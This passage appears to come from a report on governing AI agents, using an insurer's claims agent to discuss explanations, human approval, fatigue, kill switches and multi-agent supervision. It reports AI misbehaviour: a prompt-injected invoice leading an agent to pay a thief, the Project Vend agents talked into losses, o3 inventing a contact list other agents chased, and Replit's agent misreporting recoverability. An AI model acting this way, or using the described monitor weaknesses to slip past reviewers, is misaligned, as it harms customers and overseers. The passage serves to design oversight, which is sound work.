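Asking a second model whether the stated reasons were correct did not help it find the failures, because the reasons were usually correct. A strong model could spot the failures when Arunkumar V asked it whether acting on the explanation would work. An insurer reviewing its agent's refusal letters should ask the same question. It can also tell the agent to list every ground for refusal. That instruction improved the results of every open model that had room to improve.

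### Leaving the decision to a fixed rule

The insurer can avoid much of the difficulty by having an ordinary program make the decision instead of the model. The agent would read the documents and record on a form whether there is an accepted proof of purchase, whether there is a police report, and how much is claimed. The program would then refuse the claim if either document was missing. The form has no field for the clerk's note, so the note cannot influence this step directly.

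The rule that justifies the program's refusal also caused it. The program can list every condition that the claim failed. Arunkumar V recommends building explanations of eligibility decisions from the rule itself instead of from a model's account of it.

The model still supplies the facts. If it wrongly records that a bank statement is not accepted proof, the program will apply the rule correctly and refuse a valid claim. The note could influence that entry, although a clerk can check a single yes or no against the document much more easily than an overall judgement. The insurer would have to investigate a disputed entry with the methods it would otherwise have used on the whole decision.

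Some rules can't be reduced to fixed criteria. Whether the customer took reasonable care of his bicycle depends on where he left it, for how long and with what lock. Requiring a certain grade of lock would treat some careful customers unfairly, so a person could decide those cases instead.

### What the law requires

In some cases, EU law already requires more than a plausible justification. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises its judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, did not give her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires.

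The Court held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different data would have changed the result, which is what a changed-fact test measures. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. An insurer therefore cannot simply reply that its supplier keeps the model secret.

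The words "actually applied" matter for agents. If the note caused the refusal, a letter citing the missing receipt might justify the refusal under the policy, but it would not describe how the insurer used the customer's data. The duty is fairly easy to meet when the insurer applies a fixed rule, but an insurer that leaves the whole decision to a model would need test results to support its description. The judgment does not specify how strong this evidence must be.

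Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. People who suffer a significant adverse effect from a decision that an organisation based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but does not mention bicycle claims.

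It is unclear when the right to an explanation takes effect. Under the Act's timetable, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the AI Omnibus's delay to December 2027 also covers the rules for classifying the listed uses as high-risk. A rejected job applicant could argue that the right already exists because recruitment is on the list, and the employer could reply that no system on the list officially counts as high-risk yet. Companies that make such decisions would be safer preparing explanations now.

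Having a person make the final decision may not remove the duty. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, so human involvement does not take it out of the high-risk category. The guidelines allow exceptions, such as for systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. The final version was due by the end of 2026.

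In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the specific reasons a lender refused them credit. A lender that uses an agent to write those reasons faces the problem Arunkumar V measured, because an explanation that gives one true reason but omits others may not tell the applicant what would have to change to get credit.

### People give unreliable reasons too

One objection is that this standard is unfair to agents. A clerk who dislikes the customer could also refuse the claim and blame the missing receipt, whether she is lying or sincerely believes that was her reason. Companies accept such explanations from people without demanding a record of what happened in their brains.

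Akidau answers that fear of punishment pushes people towards the truth but does not affect agents in this way. He offers no measurements, but the argument is reasonable where the clerk knows the truth. Cross-examination makes lying harder still, because she has to keep her story consistent with everything else she has said. A lawyer can ask her why she accepted a bank statement from another customer last week, compare her answer with her emails and question her colleagues separately.

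When asked about an earlier refusal, a new instance of an agent may have no memory of it beyond what is in the record. Its answer is then a new interpretation of the record, not testimony. It may also agree with whatever the question suggests. Contradictions between its answers are still evidence about its reliability.

Pressure and questioning are little use against a sincere mistake, though. If the clerk does not realise that the note influenced her, she cannot confess it. Her employer would have to look for a pattern across many of her decisions, and no two of her cases are exactly alike. Agents are easier to test, because the insurer can run the same claim with and without the note as often as it likes. Organisations can therefore reasonably expect less from an agent's own account than from a clerk's, and more from tests of its behaviour.

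Both the GDPR and Article 86 require the company that is responsible for the data or uses the system to explain the decision to the customer. If a named employee reviews the test results and signs the insurer's explanation, a regulator has someone to question. She can say what the insurer tested and why it considers the refusal justified, even though she cannot know everything that happened inside the model.

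## Human approval, supervision and stopping an agent

An organisation sets permissions in advance, so they cannot settle questions that depend on circumstances nobody foresaw. Human staff handle these cases through an approval chain. A clerk who has doubts about a claim takes it to her manager, who may know that the same repair shop sent three odd invoices last month. If the manager is also unsure, or the sum is above her limit, she takes it to the head of claims. Each step moves the decision to someone who has more information or authority and has not been trying to close the case.

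In the O'Reilly essay, Akidau says employees know when to get a second opinion, and he wants companies to build an equivalent for agents. He writes that most company agents that work today rely heavily on human approval, which he considers a fine starting point but impossible to scale.

### A refund within the limit

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may issue refunds up to a certain amount. Any refund within that limit passes the permission check, but the check cannot determine whether a particular refund needs a manager's approval or the customer's consent, or whether the company has suspended refunds for the season.

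Their proposed system, AgentBound, adds a check between permission and action. It consults three separate authorities:

- the delegated authorization, which sets what the agent may do at all, such as refund up to €500
- the "behavioral constitution", a set of rules that the agent's owner writes and signs, such as requiring a manager for a customer's second refund in a month
- the "site action contract", which describes what the action does in the receiving system, including whether anyone can reverse it

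Each authority gives a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. A €300 refund might be within the agent's permission but need a manager's review under the owner's rule because it is the customer's second that month. The manager's approval satisfies that rule but does not widen the agent's permission. An €800 refund would exceed that permission, so AgentBound would block it even if she agreed, and she would have to issue it herself.

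AgentBound also produces a signed receipt for every decision that records the exact version of each rule. An auditor can later apply the same rules to the same action and confirm the decision. The receipt shows why the system allowed the refund, but not why the agent proposed it.

Some agents run on a schedule, when no user is logged in. The owner grants these agents a "standing delegation", a long-lived permission that does not itself let the agent act. Before each run, the system uses it to create a short-lived permission tied to the current rules. If the owner changes a rule on Monday afternoon, the new rule applies to Monday night's run. If the owner withdraws the standing delegation, no further runs can start.

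Kaul and colleagues define test scenarios and measures for AgentBound but report no results, so there is no evidence yet of how many bad refunds it would stop. AgentBound is not designed to prevent prompt injection, and it depends on somebody having written the right rules. It also treats a manager's approval as complete even if she gave it carelessly.

### Sorting actions by risk

Graded autonomy requires a way to decide which actions need approval. ASD and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also matters who bears the cost of a mistake. For the claims agent, the insurer might decide as follows:

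| Action | Can the insurer undo it? | Who bears a mistake? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter | Yes, until someone sends it | Nobody yet | Agent acts alone |
| Pay €380 to the account on file | Sometimes, by asking for the money back | Insurer | Agent acts alone, within a daily total |
| Pay €2,000 | Sometimes | Insurer | Clerk approves |
| Refuse a claim | Yes, but only if the customer complains | Customer | Clerk approves |
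| Delete a claim record | Only from a backup | Both | Clerk approves |

A rule based only on money would let the agent refuse claims without human approval, because a refusal costs the insurer nothing. The customer could lose €420 and never find out that the refusal was a mistake.

ASD and its partners want people to approve any high-impact action before an agent carries it out, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They also want requests to delete logs to be quarantined until a person has reviewed them. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the claims agent, which handles personal data and money, and many of the agents that companies already run.

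The same guidance recommends that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary. It also recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, but this works only if something detects the uncertainty. An agent that mistakes a forged invoice for a genuine one may not register any uncertainty. The insurer should therefore base its main triggers on facts that other software can check, such as a new bank account, a third claim in a year or several refused tool calls in a row. It can use the agent's own requests for help as a supplement.

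### Earning wider limits

ASD and its partners recommend introducing agents in phases and evaluating them continuously to decide when to widen an agent's access and when to withdraw it after failures. Akidau similarly wants companies to promote agents to more trusted work as they prove themselves, but neither source specifies how much proof is enough.

As a rough guide, if the insurer carefully checks n randomly chosen payments and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. After 300 payments without a mistake, the rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such payments. This assumes that the checkers would notice a mistake and that future claims resemble past ones. The second assumption fails if the supplier replaces the model, so the count should then start again. It is also less reliable when the limit rises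 from €500 to €5,000, because larger payments attract more skilful forgers.

The number of approvals an agent has received is poor evidence of its reliability. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. If each approval gave an agent more freedom, the agent would gain freedom fastest from the reviewers who paid the least attention.

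### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose the insurer's agents take 2,000 actions a day and 10% of them go to a reviewer. At two minutes each, the 200 requests take 400 minutes, or six hours and 40 minutes. If 1% of the requests are wrong, the day's queue contains two mistakes. The reviewer catches 90% of mistakes when she is fresh, but only 40% once the work has become routine:

| | Catches 90% | Catches 40% |
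|---|---|---|
| Mistakes caught per day | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Mistakes missed per day | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Mistakes missed in a five-day week | 1 | 6 |
| Reviewing time per mistake caught | 3 h 42 min | 8 h 20 min |

The insurer pays for the same hours whether or not the reviewer is attentive, but misses six times as many mistakes when she is not. It would also struggle to notice the decline, because her approval rate would rise only from 99.1% to 99.6%, assuming she never rejects a correct request. Reid and colleagues call this kind of overload "oversight saturation" and warn that it can persist unnoticed long before any specific failure.

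Reviewing all 2,000 actions would take ten people working the same hours. Reviewing fewer could work better if the insurer can identify the risky ones. If it sent a fresh reviewer only 50 requests a day, and these contained an average of 1.5 of the two mistakes, the reviewer would catch 1.35 of them. That is more than the tired reviewer caught in a queue four times as long.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a simulation based on 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set limit of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With the limit set at 50, 39% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 22% when she saw only 72% of all actions. No people took part, and the result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue,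 but it shows that extra approvals can reduce safety if reviewers tire in roughly this way.

### What reviewers catch

Consent fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them because there are too many. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect a reviewer on her first request of the day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the two problems make each other worse, and that using AI for a long time also erodes the skills a reviewer needs.

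The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed a single permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

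Fatigue explains only part of this result, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also testing a product it sells. Still, the invented reviewer's 40% may be generous for people who approve commands as a side task.

Reviewers who examine finished work also seem to relax with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people of agent-written code on GitHub. Approval rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents may have improved over the months studied in 2025, which would make some of the extra trust reasonable.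 The study did not measure code quality directly, so it could not separate the effect of better agents from that of reviewers relaxing.

An experiment with known mistakes avoids that problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew some Python complete tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. An insurer therefore can't rely on reviewers to report when they haven't checked well enough.

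The participants became more alert after a visible failure, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect, though these numbers are small. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when participants fixed the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed it. A two-minute approval may therefore not leave even a motivated reviewer enough time to find a subtle mistake.

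In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Sending people only serious requests would make use of that habit.

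Many requests also omit what a reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

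*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that people may need information from earlier steps to judge an action. A clerk who sees only "Pay €480 on this claim" cannot know that the account number came from an uploaded invoice. The request should show who will receive the money, where the account number came from and whether the insurer has paid that account before. Showing the agent's entire history does not fully solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people check an agent's work from a record of its steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites its finding that displays that help people find errors faster can also give them false confidence.

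### Alternatives to approving every step

**Approving a plan.** A clerk could approve the claims agent's whole plan for a claim instead of five separate tool calls. People seem to engage more with plans. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some users may have rejected a plan because they wanted something different, so the 39% figure does not measure how many dangerous plans users catch.

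Reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust, according to research cited in *Waypoint* (2026), which proposes a planning tool for coding agents. A list of steps also does not show which steps rest on guesses. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, although the agent may depart from it. Plan approval is much safer if a gate outside the agent blocks any step that is not in the plan. The insurer can also add a checkpoint before the payment, when the agent has read the invoice and the clerk can see the actual account number.

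**Sampling afterwards.** The insurer could let the agent act and have reviewers examine 100 random actions a day, with enough time to check each one properly. If 1% of actions are wrong, the sample will contain one mistake on average. If a model update raises the rate to 5%, the chance that the sample contains no mistakes is 0.6%, so the insurer would probably learn of the problem within a day. But if a rare fault affects one action in 1,000, a day's sample will miss it about 90% of the time. Sampling works well for detecting a general decline but poorly for preventing individual losses, because the review happens after the money has been paid.

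**Spending limits.** A spending limit works even when the reviewer is tired. The €500 limit on single payments is not enough, since 2,000 such payments in a day would cost €1 million. The insurer also needs one daily limit across all instances. If forty instances each had a €10,000 daily limit, they could spend €400,000 between them. Akidau adds that computing costs need a limit too, because an agent that keeps retrying can use up its budget in minutes. Spending limits do not prevent mistakes that cost the insurer no money, such as wrongful refusals.

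**Reversible actions.** *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents use drafts, trial runs, recycle bins and staged execution where the task allows. The insurer could hold every payment to a new account for two hours, giving a clerk or a fraud check time to cancel it, but honest customers would also wait two hours longer for their money. Some harms would remain irreversible, such as a stranger reading a medical record that the agent sent to the wrong address.

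For the claims agent, the best combination is probably a delay on payments to new accounts, a firm limit on the daily total, random sampling of everything else, and human approval for a short list of serious decisions. This gives reviewers fewer and harder cases. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic likewise advises against replacing careful human review with its automated check on high-stakes systems, and reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

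Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that the participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", and then approved most of the excessive actions when prompted.

The insurer can test how well people review the requests that still need their approval. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests and giving reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. They also recommend rotating reviewers and removing productivity targets that reward fast approval. If the insurer mixed ten harmless test cases into each week's queue, it could estimate within a few months how often a reviewer catches errors, without waiting for a real loss. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring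 reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, so the insurer should keep the results out of performance reviews. Otherwise a reviewer could be blamed for lapses in a job that no one could do attentively all day.

### Stopping an agent

Even good supervision will miss some mistakes, so an organisation has to be able to stop an agent quickly and repair the damage. If several agents share a key, revoking it stops all of them, so a manager may hesitate while one agent continues to do damage.

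Suppose instance 17 of the claims agent has paid €480 to the thief, and four minutes later an alert reports a payment to an account that is not in the customer's file.

The insurer first has to stop instance 17 from acting, which starts with revoking its identity. But a token that the authorization server issued a minute ago may still work, so the gate in front of the tools must also refuse the instance's calls. If other invoices could contain the same planted text, the insurer may need to suspend payments by every instance until it has checked them. The gate should also be able to block those payments while still letting the agents read files.

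Next, the insurer has to halt work in progress. Instance 17 may have passed a fraud check to a second agent, scheduled a payment for the evening or left a letter in the outgoing mail, and ending its process cancels none of these. The insurer has to cancel the queued actions, stop any other agents working on the same task and prevent the scheduler from starting a replacement with the same invoice. With a design like AgentBound's, it also has to withdraw the standing delegation. Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave records inconsistent, for example if it has marked a claim as paid before sending the money. The insurer should save the instance's memory and logs before deleting anything, because investigators will need them.

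The insurer needs to contain the effects that have already spread. It can ask the bank to hold the €480, and it can mark the claim so that no other agent relies on it. The delegation chain and task numbers in the log identify which agents received instance 17's results. If one of those agents used the false payment to update the customer's record, the insurer needs to mark that record too.

To repair the damage, an investigator uses the record to list everything instance 17 changed and decides what to do about each item, usually starting with the latest change because it may depend on earlier ones. The insurer can restore a database entry from its previous version. For a payment or a letter, it can only take a compensating step, such as reclaiming the money or writing to the customer. In the gym case that ASD relayed, a record of the previous waiting list would have let staff put the removed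 customer back in the right place. The insurer should not rely on the agent's account of what can be recovered, because Replit's agent was wrong about this.

A fast agent can do a lot of damage before a manager reads an alert, so some stops have to be automatic. In Anthropic's auto mode, the software stops the model and asks the user what to do after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the process. The insurer could suspend any instance that tries to pay two unknown accounts within a minute. False alarms would interrupt some honest claims, but a clerk could review the case and restart the work.

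ASD and its partners advise organisations to develop and test procedures for containing and recovering from a compromised agent. A test might show that the payment system keeps accepting an agent's identity for ten minutes after it is revoked, or that nobody on the night shift has the authority to revoke it.

Somebody also has to settle claims while the agent is off. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a system automates, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they must take over. Mitchell and colleagues draw on her observation and recommend that staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. If each clerk settled a few claims a week without the agent, the insurer would have staff ready to take over when it was switched off, and its reviewers would still know what a properly settled claim looks like.

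## Agents that manage and check other agents

If the insurer's agents take 2,000 actions a day, its staff can carefully review only a small share of them. Other agents could review the rest, much as supervisors do in a large claims department.

Hierarchy in such a department coordinates work and prevents abuse. A head of claims divides the claims from a flood among twenty handlers, and a handler who invents a claim for a friend needs somebody else to approve the payment. A department can coordinate well and still fail to prevent abuse, for example if its manager settles claims quickly by approving whatever the handlers send. Most experiments on teams of agents have measured how well the teams do their work, so good results do not establish that a supervising agent would stop a €480 payment to a thief.

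### Teams of agents at work

In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) had an expensive model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, manage a cheap one, GPT-5 mini, on 200 real programming problems from GitHub. The manager could not open any files. It read the problem, told the worker what to look for, wrote a plan from the worker's reports and reviewed the resulting code. Each project's own tests then determined whether the code solved the problem.

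| Set-up | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 manages GPT-5 mini | 124 of 200 (62%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| GPT-5 mini works, Sonnet 4.6 only reviews | 106 of 199 (53%) |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 101 of 200 (51%) |

The managed team did about as well as the expensive model alone while using roughly a fifth as much of that model's input and output. Almost all of the gain came from directing the worker. Reviewing finished code added only about two percentage points, even though the reviewer was the stronger model. This suggests that adding a reviewing agent at the end of a process may help little, although the score also depends on whether the worker could fix the mistakes the reviewer found.

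Liu also had GPT-5 mini manage another copy of itself. The pair solved 21 of 50 problems, while a single copy solved 22. A difference of one problem could easily be due to chance, but the pair processed about five times as much text for no benefit. The weak manager wrote plausible but wrong plans, and the worker carried them out.

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares a company-like hierarchy of agents with a flat group that discusses each question as equals. In the hierarchy, three "executive" agents plan the work, a drafter and a reviewer produce an answer, sometimes with help from a specialist, and two more agents put the answer into the required form. In tests with three models on three sets of reading and reasoning questions, the hierarchy scored higher in seven of the nine combinations and processed 46% to 79% less text in all nine.

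The hierarchy's largest gains came on two tests that score an answer by the words it shares with the correct one. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, for example, the hierarchy scored 63.1 and the flat team 31.1 on questions about short passages. A final step that trims an answer to the right form can raise such a score without improving the reasoning, so part of the advantage may come from how answers are presented. On the third test, which asks about long stories such as murder mysteries and counts only correct answers, the flat team scored higher with two of the three models.

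Wang and colleagues also found that hierarchical teams more often declined to answer questions that the passage didn't answer, a benefit that would matter to an insurer. They declined 14% to 40% of these questions, compared with 0% to 3% for single models and flat teams, but still answered most of them.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result. In one comparison, 16 agents worked on multi-stage problems such as planning a company's move to a new security system. In the centralised design, a coordinator assigned roles to the other agents, which then worked in parallel. In the other design, the agents worked in a fixed order, and each read the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or sat out. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents that chose their own roles scored 0.875 and the coordinator's team scored 0.767, on a scale from 0.25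 to 1. The gaps were similar with two other models.

Agents with complete freedom, all choosing roles at once, did worst in a smaller test with the older model GPT-4.1-mini. They scored 0.503, compared with 0.640 under a coordinator and 0.724 in sequence. They duplicated roles because they could not see each other's current work. In a more direct comparison of free and fixed roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with free roles (0.594 against 0.574), but GLM-5 did worse (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina invented the tasks and had a language model score the answers, so these differences may not carry over to real office work.

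The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Dochkina's best team had no manager, but its agents built on finished work in a fixed order, much as OrgAgent's reviewer builds on a draft. The workers under her coordinator could not read each other's results, so the comparison changed the flow of information as well as who chose the roles. In OrgAgent's flat team, seven equal agents held a long discussion. In both studies, teams that passed along finished work in an orderly way usually did better than the alternative, whoever assigned the roles. Liu's gain came from the stronger model's reasoning, which explains why it disappeared when a weak model managed a copy of itself.

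These experiments are evidence only about coordination, because none included an agent that tried to cheat its manager or an attacker who planted instructions in the material.

### An agent as chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is closer to a test of abuse prevention, because customers tried hard to exploit the agents. In the first phase, Anthropic and the AI safety testing company Andon Labs had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost.

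For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Seymour set sales targets and ruled on the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved.

Those two figures don't show Seymour's full effect as chief executive. Seymour approved lenient requests about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Refunds and store credits each cost the shop the full price of an item. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of its chief executive. An insurer could miss a similar shift from one kind of loss to another if it judged a supervising agent only by the kind of loss the agent was meant to reduce.

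Seymour and the shopkeeper used the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract that fixed the price of onions for January, both agents were ready to go ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another time, an employee convinced the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole department had voted in a poll to choose the chief executive's name. The shopkeeper then announced that a human colleague had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to restore Seymour to the role.

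According to Anthropic, a checklist and a clear division of labour seem to have helped the shopkeeper more than a boss did. The checklist in its new instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made its quotes less attractive but more realistic. A third agent took over custom clothing, so the shopkeeper could concentrate on food and drinks. Anthropic's conclusion does not come from a controlled comparison, since the models, tools and instructions all changed, and employees had begun to tire of haggling. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year.

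### Dividing powers between agents

Seymour could refuse a request, but its refusal depended on the same kind of judgement that had produced the request. Separation of duties is more dependable when agents differ in what they can do and read.

A payment tool that accepts only a claim number and an amount makes such a division easy. One agent reads uploaded invoices and sends a form with just those two fields to a second agent, which never sees the invoices. Only the second agent can pay. An instruction planted in an invoice can therefore at most inflate the amount, up to the payment limit. This protection holds even if both agents run on the same easily fooled model.

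Reid and colleagues call such a form a structured handoff and recommend it mainly to prevent misunderstandings. In their example, a chatbot asks a booking agent in ordinary sentences for a trip to Sydney. The request leaves out the departure airport and the cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the empty fields would have prompted the agent to ask. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination of this kind.

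Zhu (2026), in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, proposes a fuller division of powers:

| Group | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | The material for its current task | Only a temporary workspace |
| Review | The case it has to decide | It can approve, reject or reverse work, but cannot open a case itself |
| Supervision | Samples of almost all records | Almost nothing, though it can flag a problem or halt a task |

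At the insurer, the claims agent would propose a payment, a reviewing agent would approve or reject it, and a supervising agent would look for signs that either had gone wrong. The supervising agent could stop a suspicious payment but could not redirect it. No single agent could invent a claim, approve it and alter the record. For changes that are hard to reverse, Zhu wants a second approval from a different reviewer, a fixed check or a person.

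Like the insurer's other rules, these limits need software outside the agents to enforce them. Jing's system, which divides the work in a similar way, still needed its sandbox. Zhu has built a prototype and run small tests but makes no claims about its performance.

### When two checkers miss the same error

The reviewing agent still has to recognise a bad payment, and a second reviewer helps only if it notices what the first one misses. Let *m* be the chance that each checker misses a bad payment. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same payments. The chance that both miss a particular bad payment is:

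m² + ρm(1 − m)

The first term is the result for independent checkers, and the second is the extra risk from shared weaknesses. If each checker misses 10% of bad payments (m = 0.1), the results are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that both miss | Missed per 1,000 bad payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 91 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

A single checker would miss 100 of the 1,000 payments. Adding an independent second checker would reduce that to 10. But if the two checkers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second would still miss 55 of the 100 payments the first had missed.

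Researchers have mostly measured shared errors on test questions rather than on checks of agents' actions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Agreement was only about two percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and it increased with the models' accuracy. Buying the second checker from another supplier may therefore add less independence than the insurer expects.

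The overlap was even greater in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. The insurer could try to use that diversity by blocking a payment whenever any checker flags it, but this would cause more false alarms. If 15 independent checkers each wrongly blocked 5% of honest payments, together they would block 54% of them.

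High confidence is not a reliable sign that two models have avoided a shared mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were confident in wrong answers they shared in a small test with 46 difficult questions. The overlap was not statistically significant, so this is only a warning sign.

The 60% and 87% figures describe which wrong answer the models give when both are wrong, so they are not values of ρ, which depends on how often the models are wrong together. A rough value of ρ can be derived from the title of a paper cited in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which refers to "nine judges, two effective votes". Under a standard formula, n equally correlated judges are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so nine would be worth two if ρ were about 0.44. If that formula fits the panel, a correlation of 0.5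 between two checkers is plausible, though the correlation could be quite different for insurance payments.

The insurer can measure ρ for its own checkers by planting known bad payments in a test system. Suppose each of two checkers misses 50 out of 500, and both miss the same 23. Then 4.6% of the bad payments get past both checkers, and ρ is (0.046 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.4. Real thieves may get past both more often, because they can keep adjusting a forgery.

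Agents that communicate can also spread errors to each other, even when they run on models from different companies. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked a Claude agent to find the list, and the Claude agent created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

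Checkers should therefore record their verdicts before they see anyone else's, a practice Reid and colleagues recommend under the name blind voting. They should also work from original records where possible. The best checker to pair with a model is often an ordinary program. A program that compares the payment's account number with the customer's file is unaffected by how persuasive an invoice is, so it should rarely miss the same errors as the model.

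### Whether agents need roles and ranks

Researchers disagree about how closely a team of agents should reproduce a human organisation. Xian and colleagues want to adapt findings from organisation science to agents, keeping a principle only if it improves performance on the tasks at hand. They do not think a team of agents can simply copy the structure of the organisation it imitates. A medical system, for example, could divide its agents by specialty, like a hospital, or by step in the diagnosis. Dividing by specialty makes it easier to call on the right expertise, while dividing by step makes it easier to trace faults and enforce rules. Existing theories of organisation do not show which to choose, partly because they don't account for agents that drift out of their roles in long conversations.

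Zhu tests a human practice by asking what problem it solves and whether agents have that problem too. Like people, agents cannot take in everything at once, so it makes sense to divide information among them. Agents have no careers or morale, so rank has no obvious use. Zhu would assemble a new team for each task and dissolve it afterwards, but keep the records and the division of powers.

Dochkina calls assigning roles an "anti-pattern" because it imposes human limitations on agents that don't have them. A lawyer would need years to retrain as an engineer, but a model can take on either role immediately. In her experiments, teams of eight agents used 5,006 different role names. Her results support this view mainly for strong models, since GLM-5 did better with fixed roles in the direct comparison.

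Part of the disagreement disappears once a role is split into a description of the work and a set of permissions. Dochkina's experiments concern the description. The insurer could let an agent choose whether to approach a claim as a lawyer or an accountant without letting it approve its own payments. Dochkina's proposal for governing such teams also limits what agents can decide. They could decide how to coordinate, but only people would set the mission and values, and people would have to approve any changes to performance measures and audits.

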